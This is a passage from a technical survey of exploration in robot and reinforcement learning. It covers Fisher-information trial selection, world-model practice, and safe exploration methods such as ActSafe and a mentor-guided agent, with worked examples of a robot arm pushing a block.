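An agent cannot answer some questions by repeating the same trial. Suppose the arm pushes the block at a steady speed and measures the resistance. This force equals the block's weight multiplied by its coefficient of friction, so a reading of 2 newtons could come from a heavy block with low friction or a light one with high friction. A thousand such pushes would measure the product very accurately but could not separate weight from friction. Lifting the block once would measure its weight, and the agent could then calculate the coefficient of friction from the earlier pushes.

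Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built this consideration into a robot's exploration reward. They use Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the data is to a small change in an unknown quantity. Let $F_{mm}$ be the information about mass, $F_{ff}$ the information about friction, and $F_{mf}$ the overlap between them. With just these two unknowns, the information about mass that can't be confused with friction is

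$$F_{mm} - \frac{F_{mf}^2}{F_{ff}}$$

In the pushing example, a 1% change in mass has the same effect on the force as a 1% change in friction. If the unknowns are measured as percentage changes, all three terms equal the number of pushes $n$, up to a constant. The result is $n - n^2/n = 0$, however many times the arm pushes.

The system, QOED, first works out which physical properties it can learn about from the available data. It then rewards information about those properties, minus the overlap with the rest. In simulations of four robots, its predictions of movement had 22% less error than when the reward ignored the overlap, and 35% less than when it sought information about every property. All three versions used the same learned model and optimization method.

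Yu and colleagues then had a physical Franka arm explore three cubes to estimate their mass and friction, pick the one with the most friction, and balance a stack of cubes. QOED succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 17% for the version that ignored the overlap and 8% for the one that sought everything. Each method had 18 trials, six for each of three arrangements. No whole number of successes out of 18 gives 8%, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but QOED's advantage is large.

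Another experiment used a small vehicle with a broken wheel axle and with a cart of rocks in tow. QOED spent about half of its exploration time on mass and friction, while the other two versions spent almost 90% on them and had less time left to learn about the damaged wheel and the load. These experiments show that an agent can waste trials by seeking the wrong kind of information. They compare different ways of choosing trials but include no random explorer, so they don't measure how many trials an agent saves by choosing them instead of exploring at random.

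### Learning to explore in a simulator

A robot can also plan its exploration in a simulator that engineers have written. In *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024), a robot uses a simulator to learn movements that should reveal unknown physical properties. The robot performs these movements in the real world, adjusts the simulator to match the results, and trains its task policy in the corrected simulator. It needs only a small amount of real data because the simulator already has the right physical laws and lacks only a few parameter values.

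This depends on someone having listed the right unknown properties for the robot to estimate. Yu and colleagues point out that such methods usually rely on experts to choose these properties and are sensitive to errors in the hand-written physics. If the list includes the block's mass but not the position of the lead weight, the robot may adjust the mass to explain movements that the weight's position caused.

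Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, showed that a simulator can help with exploration even when it is too inaccurate to train a policy that works in the real world. A simulator might accurately model how to bring the block to a corner of the table but not how the block behaves there. A policy trained for the whole task would then fail, but one trained to reach many different places could still get the arm to the corner, where even random pushes would collect the missing data.

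For a certain class of environments, they proved that this approach can need exponentially fewer real trials than either transferring the task policy directly or learning without a simulator. As in the puzzle box, the saving comes from using the simulator to find the sequence that leads to an informative state, then using real trials to gather the information there.

### Practising in imagination

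Once an agent has collected its data, it can train policies for several tasks without returning to the environment. Sekar and colleagues showed this with the simulated cheetah. Plan2Explore used one set of exploration data to learn to run and flip in both directions. A Dreamer agent that had collected data only while learning to run forward could not then run backward or flip.

How many steps Plan2Explore saves depends on how many tasks share its data. For a single task, it used 1.15 million steps, as many as a Dreamer agent that trained on the task from the start, and it scored a little lower than that agent. For four tasks with the same body, it would use a million steps of exploration and 150,000 for each task, or 1.6 million, while four separate Dreamer agents would use 4.6 million.

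The largest saving that Keller and colleagues report is in Craftax, where an agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of task practice. An agent starting from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach that score, so exploration reduced task practice by a factor of 6.2. But including its five million steps of exploration, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps for its first task. It would use fewer steps in total only after learning a second task of similar difficulty. The factor of 6.2 also compares exploring with not exploring at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing where to explore.

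The best-known results on physical robots come from practising in imagination without curiosity, so the robot doesn't choose its movements to learn as much as possible. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained Dreamer directly on physical robots, with rewards for specific tasks. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or roll back onto its feet. The world model let the robot practise far more in imagination than it could have in an hour of walking.

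Similar methods now train language-model agents, which do tasks such as shopping or filling in forms on websites. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which uses a language model to simulate the website. The model reasons about what each action would do and whether the agent has succeeded, starting from recorded interactions with real environments. In some tests, agents trained only on this synthetic experience performed as well as agents trained in the real environment with two standard reinforcement learning methods. Further training in the real environment then improved them using relatively few interactions.

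DreamGym selects what the agent practises by generating new tasks that are challenging for the current agent. But the agent practises these tasks in the model, so they make imagined training more useful but don't determine which real website to test next.

More practice in imagination can increase the amount of real practice an agent needs. Keller and colleagues trained a task policy inside a fixed world model for between 5,000 and 500,000 updates. With a simulated walker, more updates improved both the policy's first attempts and its later learning. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's first attempts but slowed its later learning from real experience. Going to 500,000 slowed that learning further without improving the first attempts. They suggest that the world model was accurate for familiar states but poor at predicting what was needed for further progress,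 so the extra training entrenched what the policy could already do.

### Sending out fewer policies

Plan2Explore keeps updating its exploration policy as new data arrives. This is easy in a benchmark, but with a fleet of robots, engineers might have to retrain the model, check the new policy and install it on every robot. Training can also take days, as it did for PlayWorld. *Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments* (Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2022) therefore limited how often its agents could change policy. In the maze experiments, the agents collected a million steps in five deployments of 200,000 each.

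If every robot in a fleet plans separately with the same model, they may all go to the same uncertain place. CASCADE, a system by Xu and colleagues, trains a group of explorers to go to different places. Each explorer receives reward for disagreement along its imagined route and for ending up somewhere different from the explorers before it. For example, if the first explorer plans to push the heavy end of the block, the second has a reason to test the edge of the table.

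This diversity partly makes up for information that the robots can't use in time. Xu and colleagues proved, for a simple class of branching environments, that an agent that updates after every policy never needs more rounds on average than a diverse group that updates only between rounds. The diverse group never needs more than a group that repeats one policy. Limiting deployments can therefore increase the number of real trials an agent needs, because some robots will run experiments that another robot's results have already made unnecessary.

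Xu and colleagues' results in Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based, illustrate this. Plan2Explore had previously scored 2.1 when it could update its policy continuously, but it did worse when they allowed only 20 deployments of 50,000 steps. CASCADE recovered most of the loss under the same limits. Its gain over Plan2Explore comes from better coordination, but the reduction in deployments was a rule of the experiment.

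### When random actions are enough

Xu and colleagues also compared CASCADE with random exploration, and the result depended on how far the useful states were from the start. In mazes with several rooms, random agents covered a large proportion of the locations but seldom reached the goal. A policy trained on their data never succeeded, while one trained on CASCADE's data almost always did. An agent may visit many places without recording the few events a task depends on, so the number of different places it visits is a poor measure of what it has learned.

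Random actions often worked well for collecting varied movements with a simulated walker. Plan2Explore with a single policy did poorly there, probably because it kept collecting one kind of behaviour for the whole deployment. On four Atari games, none of the simpler methods was consistently best, and random exploration sometimes beat both versions of Plan2Explore.

Random actions are reasonable when most interesting outcomes are only a few steps away and the robot can safely collect plenty of data. They also avoid an ensemble's shared blind spots. Planning helps much more when the agent has to do several things in the right order before it can learn anything new. PlayWorld's varied instructions may be a compromise, because they can produce long, purposeful sequences of actions without an uncertainty score.

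### The time between trials

Most of these studies count steps, episodes or actions, but each trial on a real table also includes the time to put everything back. Suppose a push takes 5 seconds and a person needs 25 seconds to return the block to its starting position. The 740 pushes needed to estimate one probability would take a little over six hours, including about five hours of resets. If the arm could push the block back itself in 5 seconds, the same number of test pushes would take about two hours in total, including resets.

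Reset time can change which trial is best. A push that yields 0.40 bits but knocks the block off the table, and so needs a 25-second reset, provides 0.8 bits a minute. A push that yields 0.30 bits and leaves the block ready for the next one provides 3.6 bits a minute. An agent that maximizes information per trial would choose the first push, even though the second provides more information per minute. The exploration rewards in Plan2Explore, CASCADE and OHCAM measure only what the agent expects to learn or how varied its data will be, so they don't account for reset time.

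A world model could help avoid resets by planning several pushes in sequence, so that each one leaves the block where the next experiment should begin. The DayDreamer robot had to learn to get up before it could walk, so nobody had to reset it by hand when it fell over.

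## Why the most informative actions can be the riskier ones

Planning can reduce the number of real trials, but the agent picks the remaining ones because its models disagree about them, so they aren't typical of the actions it could take. The models may disagree because whoever collected the earlier data had good reason to avoid those actions. The agent can therefore do more damage even though it runs fewer experiments.

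### What careful data leaves out

Suppose an operator makes the robot's first recordings and keeps every push near the middle of the table to avoid breaking anything. After training, the ensemble's disagreement is low there but still high near the edge, where it has no samples. The planner picks the imagined rollout with the most disagreement, which leads to the edge. The agent is looking only for gaps in its data, but those gaps are in the riskier areas because the operator avoided them.

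This selection effect can be strong. Suppose the arm can make 1,000 different pushes, and 5 of them would break something. The operator has recorded 900 pushes, all harmless, so the 5 harmful ones are among the 100 that nobody has tried. A random push from those 100 has a 5% chance of breaking something, ten times the 0.5% chance for a random push from all 1,000. If the operator had picked the first 900 at random, the untried pushes would be no more dangerous on average than the rest, but an average of 4.5 of the recorded pushes would already have broken something.

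Random data doesn't remove the effect completely, because some dangers take several steps to reach. An arm that moves at random seldom carries a block to the edge. Accidents also tend to cut recordings short. If a driving episode ends at the first collision, it may contain hundreds of steps of ordinary driving but only one of crashing.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) provides evidence that behaving carefully leaves an agent unaware of dangers. The study compared several agents that learn from a person which states are unsafe. The baseline agents could ask about a state only after visiting it. They tended to avoid the unsafe states during training, so they never learned to recognize them and crashed frequently once deployed. The study's own method got the missing information by asking the person, who already knew what was dangerous, about hypothetical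 behaviour. It learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without visiting any.

Other exploration methods share this problem with disagreement-seeking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that common methods don't try to avoid danger. Some pick actions at random, while others, such as R-max, treat untried actions optimistically. A planner that maximizes disagreement also favours untried actions.

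### Curious agents in video games

Researchers have seen curious agents seek out hazards in games. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave an agent extra reward for unfamiliar images. They trained one neural network to copy the output of another, which had fixed random weights, and used the copying error to measure unfamiliarity. The error is larger for images unlike those the agent has already seen.

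In the game Montezuma's Revenge, once the agent had learned to collect all the points it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest this may be because dangerous states are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's experience. They don't compare how often the agent died with and without the extra reward.

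In the game Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's bird along a street. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) tracked an agent's uncertainty bonus over a 1,152-step game and examined 16 of its spikes. In 13 of them, the agent was dodging a truck or using one to get rid of the coyote. The agent was uncertain about trucks because they seldom appear. Luring the coyote under a truck was especially uncertain because the truck might hit the bird instead, but it earned 1,000 points, compared with 100 for picking up bird seed. The bonus therefore led the agent to practise a dangerous manoeuvre that was worth learning.

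In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for reaching scenes that were hard for its world model to predict. In three platform games, the agent learned to move forward, jump over obstacles and deal with enemies, because this revealed new scenery. But in The Smurfs it sometimes waited for an enemy to attack. The character then disappeared and the camera moved before the character came back, which seems to have made the world model more uncertain. However, the same agent tried to avoid flying enemies.

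None of these agents sought disagreement among world models, and dying in a game has little consequence because the game restarts. The examples show that curiosity can lead an agent into danger, but not how often.

### Most unknowns are harmless

Disagreement doesn't measure danger. In the earlier count, 95 of the 100 untried pushes would break nothing. An agent that has pushed only wooden blocks may have high disagreement about a foam one, but it can push the foam block at almost no risk. If a push above a soft mat and a push above a concrete floor both have a disagreement of 10, the agent scores them equally.

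The agent can also become certain about a harmful outcome. Once it has recorded enough blocks breaking on the floor, all five predictors will agree that the next one will break too, so the agent gets no reward for dropping it. This has the same effect as caution, but only after the agent has broken enough blocks to predict the result.

An accident can also reduce a curious agent's future reward. If the episode ends when the block falls, the agent can't collect any reward for disagreement in the remaining steps, so a planner that can predict the fall has a reason to avoid it. The strength of that reason depends on how the engineers count rewards. In experiments with curiosity as the only reward, Burda and colleagues found that their agent explored more rooms when its future curiosity reward carried over from one game to the next, but this also meant that dying no longer cut the reward off.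 The agent also has no such reason to avoid a fall that its world model fails to predict, which is likely when the data contains no falls.

### Twenty nudges or five pushes

Suppose the agent can learn about the block in two ways. It can nudge the block gently, or push it hard near the edge of the table. The numbers here are invented:

| | Gentle nudge | Push near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Information per trial | 0.1 bits | 0.4 bits |
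| Chance of irreversible damage per trial | 0.1% | 10% |
| Trials needed for 2 bits | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of damage over all the trials | about 2% | about 41% |

The last row uses the formula $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of damage in one trial and $n$ is the number of trials. An agent that maximizes information per trial chooses the pushes. It needs a quarter as many trials, but it is about 20 times as likely to cause damage.

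Fewer trials can also mean less harm. If a push near the edge were only as dangerous as a nudge, five pushes would carry a total risk of about 0.5%, compared with 2% for the nudges. The total risks would be equal if each push had a 0.4% chance of causing damage. So choosing informative trials makes exploration safer as long as they aren't much more dangerous than the trials they replace.

The example assumes, for simplicity, that information gains add up. A second push of the same kind usually reveals less than the first, so the agent would need more trials of either kind, and the total risk would rise for both.

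An agent that planned further ahead could choose differently. Suppose any damage ends the experiment, though the agent still learns from the trial that caused it. Five planned pushes then yield 1.64 bits on average, because damage often ends the experiment early, while 20 planned nudges yield 1.98 bits. With time for 20 trials, even an agent that values only information would prefer the nudges to the five pushes. But to calculate this, it would have to know that a push near the edge has a 10% chance of causing damage. It can't learn this without help if all its data comes from the middle of the table.

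### Crashes in simulated driving

Few experiments have compared how many accidents disagreement-seeking agents and other agents cause. The most relevant used InDRiVE, a simulated car that explores by seeking disagreement among eight predictors. Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained it for 500,000 steps, about 14 hours of driving, in one town of the CARLA simulator, with disagreement as its only reward. They trained two more cars the same way, except that one sought prediction errors and the other sought unfamiliar situations, using the method of Burda and colleagues.

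They then froze the cars' policies and tested them on four routes in the same town and four in a town that the cars had never driven in. A trip counted as a failure if the car hit something, crossed a lane marking, left the road, went the wrong way or didn't arrive in time. Next, they gave each car 10,000 more steps of training with a reward for driving that heavily penalized collisions. They compared the results with a DreamerV3 agent that had trained on this reward for all 510,000 steps. The table shows the average percentage of trips that failed:

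| What the car sought at first | Exploration only, first town | Exploration only, new town | After collision training, first town | After collision training, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 24% | 27% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Unfamiliar situations | 31% | 44% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| Prediction errors | 37% | 51% | 7.1% | 15.0% |
| Task reward | not tested | not tested | 7.9% | 11.6% |

Seeking disagreement doesn't have to make a car drive recklessly. The car that sought disagreement completed about three quarters of its trips before it received any reward for driving well, probably because exploration episodes also ended at the first collision or lane crossing, so a car that stayed on the road had more to explore. After the additional training, it failed about half as often as the car that had trained on the task from the start.

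However, these figures describe how the cars drove after exploring, and they combine collisions with less serious failures such as crossing a lane marking. Khanzada and Kwon don't report how many times each car crashed during the 500,000 steps of exploration, and a car could have learned to drive well by crashing often at first. They also didn't test a car that explored at random.

An earlier *InDRiVE* paper by Khanzada and Kwon (2025) found the opposite for collision avoidance. The curious car committed an infraction in 34% of episodes in the first town and 17% in the second, compared with 25% and 2% for the task-trained DreamerV3. But the paper's results may contain a mistake, because DreamerV3's lane-following figures match those of the curious car before its task training to two decimal places. This version of *InDRiVE* also penalized sharp steering during exploration, so disagreement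 wasn't the car's only reward.

The higher crash intensity in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, discussed earlier, may simply reflect the extra distance the agent drove, since both rose by roughly a quarter. In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) report significantly fewer safety violations with an agent that explores under constraints, which is some evidence from other simulated tasks that restricting exploration helps.

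A better experiment would count accidents during exploration for agents that seek disagreement, act at random or pursue a task, and would account for how much each agent learned. Suppose a random explorer crashes once in 100 steps and needs 10,000 steps to learn a good model, while a curious explorer crashes three times in 100 steps but needs only 1,000 steps. The curious explorer is three times as dangerous per step, but it crashes 30 times in total, compared with 100 for the random explorer.

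### An agent that tries everything

The driving experiments cover hours of exploration. Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens to certain agents that never stop exploring. It concerns agents with a very strong guarantee, called asymptotic optimality. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the average future reward that the agent's policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

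$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0$$

in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. The formula compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing therefore counts as optimal.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some point on, the agent never gets a recognizable opportunity to make it happen with even a small fixed probability.

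One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the theorem implies that the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself.

The proof starts by showing that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button ten times, always with a bad result, and decides never to press it again. Another environment could have produced exactly the same history but deliver maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. A program could compute that environment too, so the guarantee has to cover it. But an agent that never presses the button again would fall short of the best policy there forever. It therefore has to press the button an eleventh time, and the same argument then applies to the twelfth.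 (If the agent were already in a heaven, ignoring the button would cost it almost nothing, which is why the proof has to rule heavens out.)

The same reasoning applies to any sequence of actions that the agent keeps getting the chance to try, including one that might destroy it. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most

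$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which approaches zero as $N$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that have this kind of guarantee, some in a weaker form that applies to average performance. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by maximizing expected information gain, so the result covers some idealized forms of curiosity.

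The theorem is much less informative about practical systems. It gives no time bound, and agents like Plan2Explore don't try to become optimal in every computable environment. They stop getting rewarded for an action once their predictors agree about its outcome. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. This assumption holds in a simulator that can be reset, but not for a robot that can break itself.

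An agent can also avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs about the environment. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this change will never happen. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, more than the certain 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the change will never happen, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. It therefore stops trying, and if the change happens at step 101, it never finds out.

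### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor do its exploring. The mentor could be a person or another program, and doesn't have to be an expert at the task. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. But when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the action.

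Let $I_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The probability of handing over control is

$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}I_{m,k}\Bigr\}$$

where $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks for help. The weights $1/(m^2(m+1))$ add up to 1, which keeps $\beta$ from exceeding 1. The formula includes recent estimates as well as the current one, so the probability stays up long enough for the mentor to complete a stretch of $m$ steps.

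Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee hands control to its mentor falls to zero over time, because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it may earn more.

Mentee's test environment was a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, and an agent that fell in received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in only about 7% of steps.

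This test was easy for the mentor, who knew where every trap was. A human operator usually won't know this much, but may still avoid some dangers without recognizing them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person might never take a very dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar. An operator who only vetoed the agent's actions might let the same sequence through.

The guarantee covers Mentee's exploration but not its other actions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalization could lead Mentee to destroy itself while pursuing reward. The selection effect makes this harder to rule out, because a careful mentor's data contains few examples of danger. If the operator never pushes the block near the edge, Mentee won't go there out of curiosity, but it might still go there because it predicts, without having tested the route, that the quickest way to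 the painted square runs along the edge.

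## Screening real actions for danger before taking them

An agent that can imagine the result of a push can reject it if it looks dangerous. In the earlier count, 5 of the 100 untried pushes would break something. Suppose this screening removes 90% of the harmful pushes and, by mistake, 20% of the harmless ones. An average of 0.5 harmful pushes and 76 harmless ones remain, so the risk per push falls from 5% to about 0.7%. The agent also loses the chance to learn from the 19 harmless pushes it rejected.

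These rejection rates are invented, and the agent in the example couldn't work them out itself. Its records contain no harmful pushes, so it can't test how many its screening would catch. The screening therefore has to allow for uncertainty in its model.

### Starting from what is known to be safe

ActSafe, a system developed by As and colleagues, starts with a few policies already known to be safe. From the policies it can currently certify as safe, called the safe set, it picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain and runs it in the environment. It then updates its model with the result, which usually lets it certify more policies, and picks again. ActSafe certifies policies pessimistically, evaluating each by the worst outcome that any still-plausible model predicts.

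Suppose the block starts 20 centimetres from the edge of the table, and the arm can push with any strength from 0 to 10. The agent assumes that the block travels a distance proportional to the strength of the push, but knows only that each unit of strength moves it between 1 and 5 centimetres. The camera measures distances to within 2 centimetres, and somebody puts the block back after each push.

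In the worst plausible case, a push of strength 4 moves the block exactly 20 centimetres, so the agent can certify any strength up to 4 as safe. Of these, it is most uncertain about strength 4, for which its predictions range from 4 to 20 centimetres, so it tries that first.

| Latest result | Plausible travel per unit of strength | Strongest certified push |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 5 cm | 4 |
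| Strength 4 moved the block 8 cm | 1.5 to 2.5 cm | 8 |
| Strength 8 moved the block 16 cm | 1.75 to 2.25 cm | 8.9 |

The block actually moves 2 centimetres per unit of strength, so it would stay on the table even after a push of strength 10. If the camera readings stay this accurate, the agent's limit will rise gradually to 9 and stop there, because the agent always has to allow for a measurement error of 2 centimetres.

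In each round, the agent chooses the strongest push it can certify as safe. It needs data from the boundary of the safe set to extend that set, but acting this close to the boundary means that a mistake about where it lies can cause harm immediately.

### The objective and the limit

An engineer first assigns a cost to harmful events, for instance 1 for each collision, and sets a limit $d$ on the total cost of an episode. Let $J_c(\pi, f)$ be the average total cost of following policy $\pi$ for one episode if $f$ is the correct model of the environment. Let $\mathcal{M}_n$ be the set of models that are still plausible in episode $n$. The pessimistic estimate of a policy's cost is

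$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f)$$

In its simplest form, ActSafe then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_n(\pi) \leq d$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the epistemic uncertainty about what action $a$ will do in state $s$, and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The agent uses the plausible models in two opposite ways. When it estimates how much it could learn, it uses the model in which it would meet the most uncertainty. When it estimates harm, it uses the model in which it would do the most damage.

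For their proof, As and colleagues have the safe set grow in small steps. The agent can add a new policy $\pi$ if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ that is already in the set:

$$P_n(\pi') + \Delta(\pi, \pi') \leq d$$

Here $\Delta(\pi,\pi')$ is the largest extra cost that the difference between the two policies' actions could cause. Suppose the limit is 25 and a certified policy has a worst-case cost of 15. The agent can add a policy that might cost 8 more, since the total would be 23. It can't yet add one that might cost 12 more, because the total would be 27. It first has to gather enough data to bring the certified policy's worst-case cost down to 13.

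If $f^*$ is the real environment, the new policy is safe because

$$J_c(\pi,f^*) \leq J_c(\pi',f^*) + \Delta(\pi,\pi') \leq P_n(\pi') + \Delta(\pi,\pi') \leq d$$

The first step follows from the definition of $\Delta$. The second holds because the real environment is one of the plausible models, so the worst of them is at least as costly. The third is the rule for adding policies.

### What the theorem guarantees

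As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs keeps its average cost within the limit, starting from the first episode. The engineer chooses $\delta$, the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. They also prove that, after enough episodes, ActSafe finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could have reached in a given number of expansions.

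The theorem requires several things to be true:

- Somebody has supplied at least one safe policy, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations.
- The cost function is known, and small changes in state or action have only limited effects on the cost and on what happens next.
- The random noise follows a bell curve.
- The environment is smooth enough for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with every prediction, to be well calibrated.

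The number of episodes sufficient for the theorem's guarantee grows at least in proportion to $T^6/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the episode length multiplies that number by at least 64. The theorem shows that exploration will eventually succeed, but a number that grows this fast isn't a practical estimate of how many trials a robot needs.

The limit also applies to an average, so individual episodes can exceed it. If breaking the block counts as 1 toward the limit and $d$ is 0.01, each episode can have a 1% chance of breaking the block. Over 100 such episodes, the chance of doing so at least once is about 63%.

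### Comparing ActSafe with OPAX

As and colleagues tested ActSafe on two simulated tasks, using a Gaussian process as the model. In one, swinging a pendulum too fast counted as unsafe, and in the other, so did moving a cart too far from the centre while it balanced a pole. They compared ActSafe with OPAX, an earlier agent that seeks uncertainty without any safety limit, and with a version of ActSafe that judged safety using only its average prediction.

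Each agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring, but both of the other agents did. The version without pessimism also had a safety limit, but an average prediction was not enough to keep it within that limit. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower reward on the final task than either of the others.

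This is evidence that pessimism works, but the zero cost doesn't follow directly from the theorem. To make the calculation practical, As and colleagues replaced the strict limit with a large penalty and took the worst of a sample of imagined rollouts instead of the worst of all plausible models.

A second version of ActSafe learns from images, using an ensemble of neural networks. As and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee safety with an untrained network and no other knowledge, so they didn't enforce the safety limit for the first 200,000 (4%) of this version's 5 million steps. At 20 steps a second, a physical robot would spend nearly three hours exploring before the limit applied.

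After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less often than three other safe-learning agents in simulated navigation tasks, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. In three harder tasks with little guidance toward the goal, it broke the limit only once.

A safety limit can also make exploration more efficient. In a version of the cart and pole task that rewarded the agent only near the goal, OPAX hadn't explored enough after a million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. ActSafe succeeded after a million, apparently because the limit kept it in a smaller region that contained the goal. It wouldn't have had this advantage if the goal had been outside the region it could certify as safe.

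All of these tests were simulations. The ActSafe paper cites earlier safe-set methods that worked well on physical systems, including one that tuned a legged robot's walking controller. But those methods can adjust only a few numbers at a time, while ActSafe's image-based policy has 750,000. The hardware results therefore support the idea of expanding a safe set, but they don't show that ActSafe's neural-network version would be safe on a robot.

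### Screening with the model under suspicion

The agent uses its model to decide whether a push is safe, but it makes the push because the model may be wrong about it. ActSafe allows for this by considering many models. Its guarantee still depends on the real environment being one of them, which the agent can't verify using those same models.

Suppose the arm's motor has a second gear that engages above strength 6 and doubles the distance the block travels. After its first push, the agent judges strength 8 safe because even its worst plausible model predicts that the block will move only 20 centimetres. The block actually travels 32 centimetres and falls off the table. Distance was proportional to strength in all the plausible models, so checking the worst of them didn't reveal the danger.

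The image-based version can fail in a similar way. To approximate the worst plausible cost, it adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

$$c(s,a) + \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the action, $u(s,a)$ is the disagreement among the ensemble's models, and $\lambda$ is a number that As and colleagues adjust by hand. If the models all make the same mistake, as in the earlier failures of calibration, the penalty is close to zero even if $\lambda$ is large.

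*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a planner can make such mistakes more dangerous, because it tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The paper also points out that a model can contain enough information to do a task but not enough to do it safely. For example, a model could predict very accurately whether the block will reach the painted square without keeping track of a cup next to it.

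To get started, the agent needs some evidence from outside the model, which can come from ActSafe's warm-up, a simulator or a mentor. An operator could make the warm-up trials safer by using a soft mat or a slow arm. As and colleagues trained ActSafe in one simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then changed the robot's motor gearing and the floor's damping. Pessimism was crucial for keeping within the safety limit after the change, though it sometimes reduced the reward.

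Some protections don't depend on the agent's predictions. A raised rim around the table will stop the block whether or not the agent predicts that it will reach the edge, and PlayWorld's limits on its robot's joints work in a similar way. An engineer still has to anticipate the danger, though.

### Refusing whatever is unfamiliar

The agent could also reject any action that its data doesn't support, whether or not its models' predictions agree. LucidWM, Wen and colleagues' system for estimating the evidence behind each prediction, can do this. If its estimated uncertainty stays above a set threshold for three frames in a row, the agent turns around and then resumes its normal policy.

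Wen and colleagues tested this rule in two altered versions of a simulated maze. Of the 145 times the agent turned back, 143 were inside a room that had changed since training. In one of the mazes, the only change was new paint on the walls. Turning back there saved time, because the agent otherwise kept circling the room. If used as a safety measure, though, the rule would have kept the agent out of a harmless room.

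Another limitation of LucidWM is that, when scoring a planned route, it multiplies each imagined reward by the agent's trust in that part of the rollout. This makes the agent cautious about doubtful gains, but it also makes the agent underweight doubtful losses. If the model predicts a fall with a penalty of 30 and the trust is 0.35, the penalty counts as only 10.5. To screen for danger, a planner should count a doubtful loss in full or increase it, as ActSafe does.

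The agent also needs a safe alternative when it gets a warning. An agent in a maze can turn around, but a walking robot that is losing its balance can't just stop. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the alarm came eight steps before a simulated body fell. That might be enough to recover, but only if the robot has already learned how.

### What caution leaves unknown

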